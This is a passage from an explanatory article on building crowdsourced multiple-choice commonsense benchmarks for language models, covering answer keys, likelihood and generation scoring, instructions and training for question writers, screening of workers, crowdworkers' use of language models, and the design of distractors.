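# Building crowdsourced multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense for language models

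## What a crowdsourced commonsense question is and how models are scored on it

A commonsense benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to test whether a computer program has the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. Most of the well-known ones for language models (programs that learn from text to predict text, and that underlie chatbots) are multiple-choice, and paid online workers wrote and checked much of their content. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because a script only has to compare the chosen option with the stored one, but somebody has to decide which answer to store for each question.

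The field has no sharp definition of common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe it as a broad body of background knowledge about physical objects, events, social relations, beliefs, goals, emotions, norms and likely consequences, rather than a single skill. Benchmark makers usually also mean knowledge that texts leave out. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, wanted questions that turn on facts trivial to people but seldom stated on the web, because people do not bother to report the obvious, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, give the example that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow, which everyone knows but hardly anyone has had reason to write down. Facts about how long things take also tend to go unstated. Most people know that a vacation lasts longer than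 a walk, the example Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) use in their title, *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*.

### The parts of an item

Here is an invented question of the usual kind:

> Dana is walking to a friend's new flat for the first time when her phone battery dies. What will she most likely do next?
>
> 1. Ask a passer-by for directions.
> 2. Look up the address on her phone.
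> 3. Unpack her suitcase.

The situation, question and options together are called an item. The situation and question form the stem, and the three numbered lines are the options. Option 1 is the answer key, the option scored as correct. The other two are distractors, which are meant to be wrong. The fact that a dead phone cannot show an address is not in the stem, so anyone who rejects option 2 has supplied it from memory.

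In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) write the same structure in symbols. Given a stem $q$ and a set of choices $C$, the test-taker must pick the best answer $a \in C$ and avoid the distractors $D = C \setminus \{a\}$. "Best" means that the key has to be the most plausible choice listed, but not the only possible outcome.

### Writers, checkers and where the key comes from

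A crowdsourcing platform is a marketplace for small paid tasks. A researcher posts a task with instructions and a price, and any registered worker who meets the stated qualifications can take it. CommonsenseQA, Social IQa, WinoGrande and MC-TACO were all built using Amazon Mechanical Turk; Prolific is another such platform. Writers invent stems and options under instructions that vary considerably between projects. Checkers then answer the finished items, and the researchers see whether their answers match the writer's.

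Checking a question can cost less than half as much as writing it. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid writers $0.40 for a pair of near-identical sentences and checkers $0.03 for each sentence they judged. With three checkers per sentence, each question cost about $0.20 to write and $0.09 to check. They kept a question only if most of its checkers chose the intended answer, found it clearly more plausible than the alternative, and could not have reached it by word association alone. About a third of the questions failed these checks.

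Other benchmarks set different thresholds for keeping a question. Talmor and colleagues gave each question to two checkers and kept it if at least one chose the intended answer. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) required a majority of three checkers, and ran a second round with five for the items set aside for testing models. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) took passages from video captions and how-to articles, and used each passage's actual continuation as the correct answer instead of having a worker write one. The distractors were machine-written continuations.

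The oldest set in the table below, COPA (the Choice of Plausible Alternatives), predates this method. Researchers wrote its items themselves. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) report in *SemEval-2012 Task 7* that two raters disagreed on 26 of the 1,000 items, which the researchers then replaced. The table includes COPA because its format, a premise with a more plausible and a less plausible alternative, became a model for later sets.

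| Benchmark | Year | Size | Options | Source material | Who set the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2011 | 1,000 items | 2 | None; the researchers' own sentences | The researchers; two raters agreed on every final item |
| CommonsenseQA | 2018 | 12,247 items | 5 | ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts | The concept that the writer had to build the question around; at least one of two checkers chose it |
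| Social IQa | 2019 | 37,588 items | 3 | ATOMIC, a graph of short events with their causes and effects | The writer; a majority of checkers agreed |
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 70,000 items | 4 | ActivityNet video captions and WikiHow articles | The source text, through its real continuation |
| PIQA | 2019 | About 21,000 items | 2 | Do-it-yourself guides on instructables.com | The writer; the makers dropped items with low agreement among checkers |
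| WinoGrande | 2019 | 43,972 items (12,282 after filtering) | 2 | Topic words from WikiHow articles | The writer; a majority of three checkers agreed |
| MC-TACO | 2019 | 1,893 questions with 13,225 candidate answers | Varies | Sentences from MultiRC, a reading test | Four checkers, unanimously |

Six of the seven are forced-choice tests, in which the person or model must pick exactly one option. In MC-TACO, the person or model instead labels each candidate answer "likely" or "unlikely", and several candidates for the same question may be likely.

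### Scoring by likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Testers can therefore score a model on a multiple-choice item without having it answer anything. They attach each option in turn to the stem $x$ and add up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens:

$$\ell_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

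Here $a_i^j$ is the $j$-th token of option $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of tokens in that option. The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Since no log-probability is above zero, extra tokens pull the total down, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that the raw sum may often just select the shortest option. The usual correction divides by length:

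$$s_i = \frac{\ell_i}{m_i}$$

Suppose option 1 has two tokens with probability 0.2 each, and option 2 has six tokens with probability 0.4 each. Summing the natural logarithms of these probabilities gives −3.2 for option 1 and −5.5 for option 2, so option 1 scores higher. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives −1.6 and −0.9, so option 2 scores higher, even though the model's probabilities haven't changed.

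Some testers divide the option's log-probability by its length in characters or bytes, so that the result does not depend on how a particular model splits words into tokens. Others subtract $\log P(a_i)$, the log-probability of the option without the stem, to cancel the advantage of phrases that are common in any context. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for model evaluation, compared such schemes across 15 models and chose one for each dataset. WinoGrande needs none of these corrections, because the scored text is identical for both options and only the text before it differs. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) calls the choice of scheme somewhat arbitrary and notes that it affects how models rank.

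Dividing by length doesn't fully remove the effect of length either. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found that longer endings in HellaSwag tend to get higher per-token scores. One explanation they offer is that the later words of an ending are easier to predict given the earlier ones. Length-normalised likelihood is still common, and Gevers and Daelemans (2026) used it for all 23 models they compared.

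### Scoring by asking for an answer

The other method, which is closer to an exam, puts the stem and all the numbered or lettered options in the prompt, and the model has to output the label of one. This also works for commercial models whose makers give no access to the probabilities. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the tester lists the lettered options and then compares the likelihoods of the letters alone. Balepur and colleagues consider such first-token probabilities too brittle and ask for a structured written reply instead.

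Scoring by likelihood and scoring by generation can give different results for the same model. Chizhov and colleagues scored two models of about 32 billion parameters on HellaSwag both ways. OLMo-2 got 87% by likelihood and 86% by generation, but Qwen-2.5 got 84% by likelihood and 92% by generation.

Part of the reason is that the model processes each option alone under likelihood scoring, but has the whole list under generation and can choose the least bad option. Qwen's results fit this explanation. On questions where an automated annotator had judged every option implausible, Qwen matched the answer key 83% of the time under generation and 70% under likelihood scoring. But OLMo matched it 75% of the time under both methods, so having the full list does not help every model.

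An option's likelihood also depends on things other than plausibility, such as how common its wording is. "Accost a pedestrian for directions" describes the same act as the first option in Dana's item but would probably score worse, because the phrase is rarer. Typos and clumsy grammar also lower the score. Generation has a different weakness, which is that results depend on how the instruction is worded. Chizhov and colleagues cite a study in which an OLMo model's HellaSwag accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% as the instruction changed.

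Training can also make the two scores differ. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), small models trained to output the correct label did consistently worse when they were scored by ranking the option texts by likelihood. Learning to output the correct label had not reliably led the models to assign the correct answer a higher probability. Leaderboards should therefore not list likelihood scores and generation scores in the same column.

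### Chance levels and the ceiling

A model that guesses at random among $k$ options is right $1/k$ of the time: 50% with two options, 33.3% with three, 25% with four and 20% with five. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from chance to perfect on PIQA, (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50, but half of the way on CommonsenseQA, (0.60 − 0.20)/0.80. MC-TACO needs its own baseline because its stricter measure gives credit for a question only when the model judges every candidate answer correctly. Random guessing does this on 8.1% of questions.

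Wrong answer keys lower the score that a model with perfect common sense can reach. If 50 of a test's 1,000 items have wrong keys, a perfect model picks the best option every time but matches the key on only 950 items, so it scores 95%. A model that scores 97% must have agreed with at least 20 of the wrong keys, so a gain above 95% is a sign of something other than common sense. Ties also lower the perfect model's score. If another 100 items have two equally good options, it has no grounds for choosing between them and will match the key on about half, which brings its expected score down to 90%. In general, with a share $e$ of wrong keys and a share $t$ of two-way ties, a perfect model's expected score is $1 - e - t/2$.

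Models now score near the top of the scale on several commonsense benchmarks. When HellaSwag appeared in 2019, the best model scored 47.3%, against 95.6% for people (a majority vote of five workers). By March 2023, GPT-4 had reached 95.3% on the leaderboard kept by Zellers and colleagues. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024) reports that COPA scores rose from 60–65% in 2012 to 97.6% for Llama 2 70B. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5% on WinoGrande, where people score 94%.

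More recently, Balepur and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four of the sets. The models averaged about 78% on CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, 80% on Social IQa and 91% on PIQA. These averages understate the best models' performance. Across all twelve benchmarks in the study, GPT-5 averaged 88%, while two smaller Gemini models averaged 53% and 56% and lowered the mean.

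### One key, many possible answers

Anyone can point out a wrong answer key in arithmetic, but this is rarely true of commonsense questions because several answers can be reasonable. Dana might ask a passer-by, but she might also find a café and charge her phone, turn back, or walk on from memory. If the café option replaced the suitcase option, the question would have two defensible answers. Which one a worker marks as more likely may depend on whether they live in a city or in a village with no café.

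Makers of these tests have known from the start that the option marked wrong may still be possible. Gordon and colleagues write of a COPA example that both alternatives are conceivable, but people have no trouble seeing which is more plausible. Bisk and colleagues show a PIQA item about keeping all the clocks in a house accurate. Both solutions may be technically correct, and the answer marked correct is the more convenient one, so the item tests judgement about preference as much as about physics.

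In HellaSwag's video-caption questions, the correct ending describes what actually happened next in the video. Even so, people picked it only 60% of the time once a filtering program had selected machine-written endings that were hard to tell from real ones. Zellers and colleagues raised that to 94% by replacing the fake endings that workers rated as realistic and keeping the contexts on which workers agreed most. The high human score is therefore partly a result of which questions they kept.

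Zhou and colleagues went furthest in dropping the idea of a single right answer. They treat plausibility as a matter of human judgement, with "no absolute truth" behind it, and they kept a candidate answer only if all four checkers gave it the same verdict. An expert annotator who worked through 100 of the questions still matched every verdict on only 75.8% of them. Zhou and colleagues expected such disagreement, because they take common sense to be what most people agree on, and any one person may disagree with the answer key.

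## Instructing, training and screening the people who write the questions

Workers who write questions get a page of instructions and some source material. They write the stem and, in most of these benchmarks, also supply the answer key. Checkers can throw out a bad item later, but they can't fix it.

PIQA and the other large crowd-written benchmarks give each writer something to start from, because workers who are asked only for questions that need common sense tend to think of the same familiar things. Bisk and colleagues found a similar problem before settling on PIQA's final form, when they asked workers only to name a task and a tool for it. Workers kept naming forks and knives from the kitchen and hammers and drills from the garage, and rarely thought of other things they might own, such as sidewalk chalk or shower curtains.

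### Four starting points for writers

For CommonsenseQA, Talmor and colleagues used ConceptNet, which stores triples of two concepts and a relation, such as (gambler, CapableOf, lose money). After dropping very general relations, long concepts and near-identical pairs, they had 236,208 triples. They grouped triples with the same first concept and relation into sets of three. For instance, one writer saw "river" with "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", and had to write three questions that mention a river, each with a different one of the other three words as its only right answer.

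"What might you see at a river?" doesn't work as a question because all three concepts are places on or near a river. The question has to contain something, usually background knowledge, that separates a waterfall from a bridge. Talmor and colleagues also told writers to avoid words strongly associated with the answer, such as "open" when the answer is "door".

The weakness of this prompt is that it fixes the answer before the question is written, even if that answer is a poor one. For "valley", the writer in the example asked where someone is if they are crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body. "Valley" has to be a better answer than "bridge", "bank" and "island", and it isn't obvious that it is. Writers also never saw the relation between the concepts, so they often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" came from a triple about location. Coverage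 is also uneven, since 47% of the questions came from the location relation.

For Social IQa, Sap and colleagues took short event phrases with blanks from ATOMIC, such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor", and paid workers $0.35 each to turn them into sentences ("Alex spilled food all over the floor"). A program then attached a question from one of ATOMIC's nine types of inference, such as what Alex will want to do next or needed to do beforehand. Writers in the next task lengthened the event by 7 to 25 words, refined the question if necessary and wrote two right answers.

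Templates let the makers, rather than the writers, control the mix of questions. In Sap and colleagues' finished set, 29% ask what someone will want, 21% how someone will react and 12% why someone acted. But templates also make the questions repetitive. The training questions use only 1,165 different words, compared with 15,764 in the situations that precede them. The templates also do not specify how likely an answer must be to count as right. Sap and colleagues accepted that a question can have several right answers by asking for two, and picked one of them at random for the finished item.

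For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues gave each writer a link to a do-it-yourself project on instructables.com. On the form, they asked for two tasks that the project brought to mind and warned writers not to summarise the page. For each task, the writer entered a goal, a solution and a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. Asking for two tasks made it more likely that one would come from late in the project, where the writer has to spell out what has already happened.

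The projects helped writers think beyond forks and hammers, but they also brought in trade knowledge. During checking, the makers often had to drop correct solutions that only someone who knew, say, woodworking vocabulary could judge. A writer who has just read a project page may also use terms that other people don't understand, so the form included a question about whether the goal made sense by itself.

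WinoGrande has the strictest format. It is modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 problems written by experts. One of them is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" refers to the trophy. Changing the trigger word "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Sakaguchi and colleagues asked workers to write pairs of sentences like these, each sentence 15 to 30 words long, with at least 70% of their words in common. Each pair also had to include a word that the writer picked from a randomly assigned WikiHow article. In pilot runs, this rule greatly widened the range of topics.

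With paired questions, a model that always favors one answer does no better than chance. If it prefers "trophy" because the word is more common or comes first, it gets one twin right and the other wrong. However, the trigger word itself can still give the answer away. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", "predators" suggests lions even without the rest of the sentence. Writers also relied on formulas, such as matching a pleasant word to the pleasant half of the sentence. In one pair, a monkey loves balls and ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" or "dull".

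Sakaguchi and colleagues later ran a filtering program to remove such items, but it often removed one twin and kept the other, which left nothing to offset any bias toward one answer in the remaining question. They put the share of unpaired questions in the filtered set at about a third, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a review of the field, puts it at slightly more than half. The review also concludes that many of the filtered sentences don't meet the criteria for Winograd schemas.

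### What the instructions have to contain

Writers who are given a concept, an event or a web page as a topic still need to know which questions about it belong in the test and when an answer is good enough to count as correct.

MC-TACO, by Zhou and colleagues, tests five kinds of knowledge about time: how long an event lasts, how often it happens, when it happens, what order events come in, and whether a state persists. Each question had to concern one of the five, and a word or phrase copied from the source sentence could not be enough to answer it. Writers also had to supply a correct answer, which showed at least that they could answer their own question. Two other workers then checked each question against these requirements and for grammar and logic, and the project kept a question only if both approved it. The people who later labelled the candidate answers could still mark one as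 "invalid" instead of "likely" or "unlikely".

This list omits three things that writers need. The first is a ban on trivia, because a fact that people have to look up is not common sense, however short the question is. PIQA's woodworking terms show how easily such facts get in. The second is a way to turn down a bad prompt. PIQA's form let writers switch to a different project if they didn't like the first, and a similar option would help a CommonsenseQA writer who can't think of a decent question for "valley". The third is a rule for ambiguous cases. "There must be only one correct answer" is a common instruction, but it gives writers no way to check whether a question meets it.

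Take Dana again, whose phone dies on the way to a friend's new flat. Suppose the instruction says: "Write a question about this situation that requires common sense and has one correct answer." Two conscientious workers could read this in quite different ways, and a checker would have nothing to hold their questions against. Here is a version that a checker can apply:

> Write one question about what a person in this situation will probably do, want or feel, and the answer you expect most people to give. The answer must depend on a fact that most adults know from daily life and that the text does not state. Write that fact down. Nobody should be able to answer by copying words from the text, or need to look anything up or know a particular trade. Write down the second-best answer you can think of. If more than one person in five would prefer it, add a detail to the situation or start again.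 If the situation does not suit any such question, press "skip" and say why. You will receive the same pay.

"What happened to Dana's phone?" fails rule 2, and "Which metal is in the battery?" fails rule 3. "What will Dana do next?", with the answer "Ask a passer-by for directions", passes the first three rules, and the writer would record the fact that a dead phone can't show an address. But the question fails rule 4, because many people would look for a café and charge the phone. The writer can fix this by adding that there are no cafés or shops nearby.

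The one-in-five limit is arbitrary, and writers will often misjudge whether a question meets it. But researchers can check by showing both answers to ten people and dropping the question if more than two prefer the runner-up. They have no comparable test for whether a question "requires common sense".

Instructions also need examples of questions that the researchers would accept and questions that they would reject, with the reasons. Most writers will learn more from these examples than from the rules.

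### Writers copy the examples

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions given to the workers who wrote 14 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they identified by hand the most frequent pattern of wording in the worked examples, then counted how often it occurred in the finished dataset. On average, 73% of the examples shared one pattern, and about 60% of the questions workers wrote followed it too. They call this repetition of patterns from the instructions "instruction bias".

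| Benchmark | Pattern | Share of instruction examples | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (duration questions) | "How long did/was/does …" | 100% | 87.6% |
| WinoGrande | "because/so/while/since/but the …" | 73.7% | 63.1% |
| PIQA | "How do/can …" | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| Quoref (a reading test) | "What is the (full/first/last) name …" | 36.4% | 60% |

People might ask about duration with "how long" whatever examples they see. To check this, Parmar and colleagues asked NLP graduate students to write questions from the MC-TACO and Quoref instructions, with and without the examples. "How long" opened 68% of the duration questions when the students saw examples and 38% when they didn't. For Quoref's "What is the name", the shares were 32% and 8%. The students also used ten different patterns for duration without examples but only four with them. So the subject accounts for part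 of the repetition and the examples for a good deal of the rest. The survey covered only ten people, none of them paid per question, so the exact percentages mean little.

Repetition can also inflate scores. On seven of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that follow the dominant pattern. They scored the models from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer. The smaller models averaged 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it, while the larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap to four points for the smaller models and less than two for the larger ones.

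These models date from around 2019 and had well under a billion parameters, and the larger ones already did better. Testers now usually score a general-purpose model without first training it on the benchmark's own questions, so this route to a high score matters less than it did. Thin coverage is still a problem. If nearly nine in ten questions in a test of how long things take are phrased the same way, the test shows little about how models handle other phrasings.

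Parmar and colleagues recommend more varied examples, and suggest showing each writer a different random sample from a growing pool of accepted questions. They also recommend counting patterns during collection. Adding more examples may not be enough, because five of the 14 datasets contain the dominant pattern more often than their instructions do, even though those five had relatively long lists of examples.

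### A few writers, many questions

Examples make different writers more likely to use the same phrasing. A dataset can also become uniform because few people wrote it. CommonsenseQA had 122 question writers, but ten of them produced more than 85% of the questions. Talmor and colleagues accepted only writers who had at least 75% of their questions pass checking, and researchers naturally tend to send more work to people who do it well.

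Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether a model can benefit from this. They evaluated BERT-base, a standard language model at the time, on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (science questions) and MNLI (sentence pairs).

Adding the writer's identification number to each question raised a model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, although the second gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The number contains no information about the question itself, so it can help only if writers have habits that go with their answers. The model was then trained to guess who had written each question without seeing the number. It identified the five people who wrote the most CommonsenseQA questions with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It did much worse on MNLI, which had 380 writers.

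In their last experiment, they held back all the questions by certain writers and trained the model on everyone else's. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size for each of five groups of less active writers. On CommonsenseQA, the changes ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5, and varied too much between repetitions to support a conclusion.

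A model might score poorly on a writer's questions just because they are hard. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% and 30% of a busy writer's questions into the training set and tested the model on the rest. On both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all five of the busiest writers. Accuracy would not have risen like this if the questions were just hard, so the model must have been learning how each writer writes questions.

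"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" recommends having different people write the training and test questions, and testing the model on questions from new writers during collection. This prevents scores from being inflated by the model's familiarity with particular writers, but it doesn't solve the narrower problem that ten people's habits and interests determine most of the content of CommonsenseQA's questions.

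### A trial of four ways to train writers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four procedures and compared the questions they wrote. Each worker read a passage and wrote two four-option questions about it. The task was reading comprehension, so the results may not fully carry over to commonsense questions, but nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on those.

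Workers in the baseline group only wrote questions. Those in the justification group also explained, in one to three sentences, how to reach the answer and what made the question difficult. As training, the other two groups took two quizzes on what makes a question clear, difficult and creative, wrote sample questions, and then worked through three small rounds. After each round they received feedback, and only the top 80% advanced. In the expert group, three researchers graded the questions, which took about 30 minutes of expert time per worker. In the crowd group, researchers graded only the first round, and then the best fifth of the workers took over the grading. Of the 150 people who finished the tutorial, a fifth reached the final round.

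Each procedure yielded about 1,500 questions. Nangia and colleagues then had ten people answer a sample of each set, and compared human accuracy with that of two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. The last two columns below cover only the questions on which all the annotators agreed.

| Procedure | Cost per question | Unanimous questions in the sample | RoBERTa's gap to people | UnifiedQA's gap to people |
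|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 71% | 7.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Justification | $2.00 | 65% | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 59% | 9.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 58% | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |

Requiring written justifications did not help by itself. Nangia and colleagues read 100 of them and found that 48 were copies or near-copies of others, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Writers would do the same with the fact required by rule 1 in Dana's example, unless somebody reads the entries and turns away writers who paste them.

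Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap between people and models. Crowd feedback cost more and widened it less, probably because the workers who took over the grading often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.65 for the experts. The costs in the table include the practice rounds, whose questions Nangia and colleagues threw away. After training, questions from both feedback groups cost $1.75 each, the same as the baseline, so training is better value for a large dataset than for a small one.

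The benefit is less clear if the disputed questions stay in. Across the whole sample, UnifiedQA trailed people by 3.0 points on the expert-feedback questions and by 3.3 on the baseline ones, which is no improvement. Trained writers produced harder questions, but also more that people disagree about. Those can be deleted as mistakes in a reading test, but some disagreement about commonsense questions is genuine, and rewarding writers for subtle wrong answers may well encourage items with two defensible options. Anyone who copies this procedure for common sense should probably have graders check that the second-best answer is really worse before they rate the question's difficulty.

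Feedback also made the answer harder to guess without the question. A model that saw only the passage and the options was right 69.9% of the time on the baseline set and 52.0% on the expert set. With the options alone, it scored about 35% on all four sets, ten points above chance, so training the writers didn't help there.

Nangia and colleagues also estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 90 models. By this measure, two older datasets, CosmosQA and QuAIL, are harder than anything the trial produced. Writers for both had been steered towards particular kinds of question, such as those about causes or time. Their passages also came from different sources, including blogs and personal stories, which may have affected the difficulty too. Still, the comparison suggests that a well-chosen constraint in the task can raise difficulty as much as weeks of feedback, with almost no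 added work or expense.

### Screening writers and checkers

Before training anyone, researchers decide who may take the task. Platforms record how often earlier clients accepted a worker's submissions, and researchers usually start by requiring a minimum approval rate. Sakaguchi and colleagues required 99% approval and 5,000 accepted tasks, while Nangia and colleagues required 98% and 1,000. These records don't measure whether a worker can write a good question.

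A qualification test measures the relevant skill more directly. For PIQA, applicants saw pairs of goals and solutions, some well formed and some too vague to use, and had to sort more than 80% of them correctly. Nangia and colleagues gave people applying to check questions five questions with known answers and admitted anyone who got at least three right. 60% of applicants passed. A pass mark like this keeps out most people who click at random, but someone guessing among four options would still pass about one time in ten.

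People who pass a test may still stop paying attention afterwards. The usual safeguard is to mix in hidden check questions, to which the researchers already know the answer. In the Nangia trial they made up 10% of the checking task. Workers who fell below 50% on them lost their access, which happened to seven people, and those who did well earned a bonus. On a commonsense test the hidden questions have to be ones that practically nobody disputes. If the café answer to Dana's problem counted as a failure, the check would remove people for living in a different sort of place. (Researchers can also drop unreliable annotators after labelling, which raises the same worry.)

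A minimum completion time screens out people who can't have read the page. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* and discarded responses that took less than two minutes, when most took about 14. A cutoff that low removes only the most obvious cases, but a higher one starts to exclude fast readers and workers who have learned the task.

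Pay matters because most platforms pay by the piece, so every extra minute a writer spends on a question lowers their hourly wage. Bisk and colleagues and Nangia and colleagues both aimed for at least $15 an hour. Talmor and colleagues report that writing and checking a question cost $0.33 in total. None of these projects varied the pay while holding everything else constant, so we can't tell from them how much higher pay improves the questions. Nangia and colleagues call their good results "weak evidence" for fair wages.

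Cohen, Merhav and colleagues (2023) relied heavily on personal feedback to build *HeQ*, a Hebrew reading test. They recruited native speakers on Prolific and marked a trial task for correct answers, careless errors and wording copied from the passage. Those who passed received individual comments after each batch. Workers who improved got more work, and the others lost access. As workers gained experience, the researchers reviewed their work only at random and spent the time saved on newcomers.

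The grading scale used by Cohen and colleagues is worth borrowing. They rejected faulty or unclear questions and sorted the rest into three grades. "Verified" questions are acceptable but easy, or close in wording to the passage, "good" questions use different words, and "gold" questions require inference. A commonsense project could use nearly the same scale, with "gold" for questions that need a fact the text leaves out. Writers can see from a grade what to aim for next, which they can't from a plain acceptance or rejection.

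The project produced 30,147 questions. Cohen and colleagues reviewed about a third of the data and rejected 6.4% of that, mostly from writers they later disqualified. In a final sample of 200 questions, 93% of those based on Wikipedia and 97% of those based on news were sound. They report that most writers improved markedly after several rounds, but they had no comparison group, so HeQ shows that the method can produce a clean dataset but not that feedback was the cause. Keeping the same writers for so long also risks the problem that Geva and colleagues measured.

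### Workers who hand the task to a language model

All of this assumes that a person does the writing. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West were among the first to test that assumption, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. They trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries, using summaries that people had written years earlier and others from ChatGPT. It was right 99% of the time when tested on texts of known origin.

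One study of crowd workers who summarised medical abstracts estimated that between 33% and 46% of the summaries came from a language model, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold. Keystroke records support the estimate, since the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed entirely by hand. But the study covers only 46 summaries, and the task is close to a worst case for language model use, because summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and trivial for a model.

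Within weeks, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran the same task on Prolific in a larger study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, and found a rate of language model use of about a third among 168 workers. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined three wordings of the request with three ways of presenting the abstract. The request said nothing about language models, appealed indirectly for human work, or directly asked workers not to use language models. The abstract appeared as normal text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

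With no countermeasure, the classifier's estimate of the rate at which workers used language models was 27.6%. The estimate was 24% with a direct request alone, and adding either technical obstacle to the request brought it down to about 16%. The indirect appeal, which asked workers to use their own words, had no clear effect.

The countermeasures had drawbacks. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those by workers who had read the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Blocking paste also removes one of the best signs that a worker has copied text from elsewhere. Asking workers afterwards reveals little, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the strictest indicators, such as an impossibly short completion time, admitted it.

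Model-written summaries scored higher than human ones on the keyword measure, but were much more alike. A benchmark may have a bigger problem than this similarity if a model writes both the question and the right answer. The answer key then records what that model rates as plausible, and a high score partly measures how closely one model's answers match another's. Checkers who look only for errors won't notice, because the question will usually be fluent and the answer sensible.

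Those figures are from 2023, and the tools have changed since. Current models read images easily, so showing the text as a picture is no longer much of an obstacle to using them. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of language-model use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers miss some of it. These percentages are of researchers who noticed signs of language models, not of workers who used them, and researchers with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted to using language models on open-ended questions.

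Most of the 44 researchers had expected machine-written text, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions. Two thirds of this last group warned workers, 61% used attention checks, 32% disabled copying and pasting, and 19% added a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs). They still received machine-written text. Researchers recognized it mostly by its familiar style and by how suspiciously fast it was submitted. A worker can avoid both signs by asking the model for a plainer style and waiting before submitting. Only five of the 44 used detection software, and Velutharambath and colleagues consider none of it reliable enough to act on. Afterwards, 57% excluded the suspect answers, while 14% kept them without special treatment. Nine respondents had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

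Hidden check questions catch people who click at random, but not workers who pass each question to a current model, which will answer nearly all of them correctly. This is more of a problem for common sense than for most subjects, since models already do well on the existing tests. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite work by Westwood (2025) on programs that complete whole surveys without a person and are even harder to detect.

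The remaining options are to make the work hard to hand over to a language model, or to know the people who do it. Many respondents to the survey favoured short, meaningful and engaging tasks. Where purely human answers are essential, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest considering laboratory studies or supervised online sessions, and one respondent preferred a small in-house group with random checks on its work. A small group makes it easier to know who wrote each question, but it also concentrates the writing among a few people, as Geva and colleagues found in CommonsenseQA. A project using one therefore needs to cap how many questions each person may write and keep some writers only for the test set.

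## Making wrong answers that do not give the right one away

A distractor has to meet two conflicting requirements. People who read the stem must find it clearly worse than the answer key, but people who see only the options must not be able to tell that it is wrong. In Dana's item, "Look up the address on her phone" meets both, because it is a normal thing to do on the way to a new flat and only the dead battery in the stem rules it out. "Unpack her suitcase" meets only the first. The other two options are about finding a place, so anyone can guess that the suitcase is wrong and then has an even chance between the two that remain. The café option fails the first requirement, because many people would choose it after reading the stem.

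An annotation artifact is a pattern in the options that reveals the correct answer without the intended reasoning. Writers leave these patterns without noticing, and checkers rarely catch them because each item looks fine by itself and the pattern only appears across hundreds of items.

### Story Cloze and the style of wrong endings

The Story Cloze test consists of four-sentence stories, each with a right and a wrong ending. In one story, John acts silly to attract a girl at work. In the right ending, she gives him a second chance. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

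One precaution against artifacts was to have the same worker write both endings to a story, so that differences between writers could not give away the right one. Each ending also had to make sense when read alone, and other workers rated the completed stories. Nine simple programs scored at about chance on the test.

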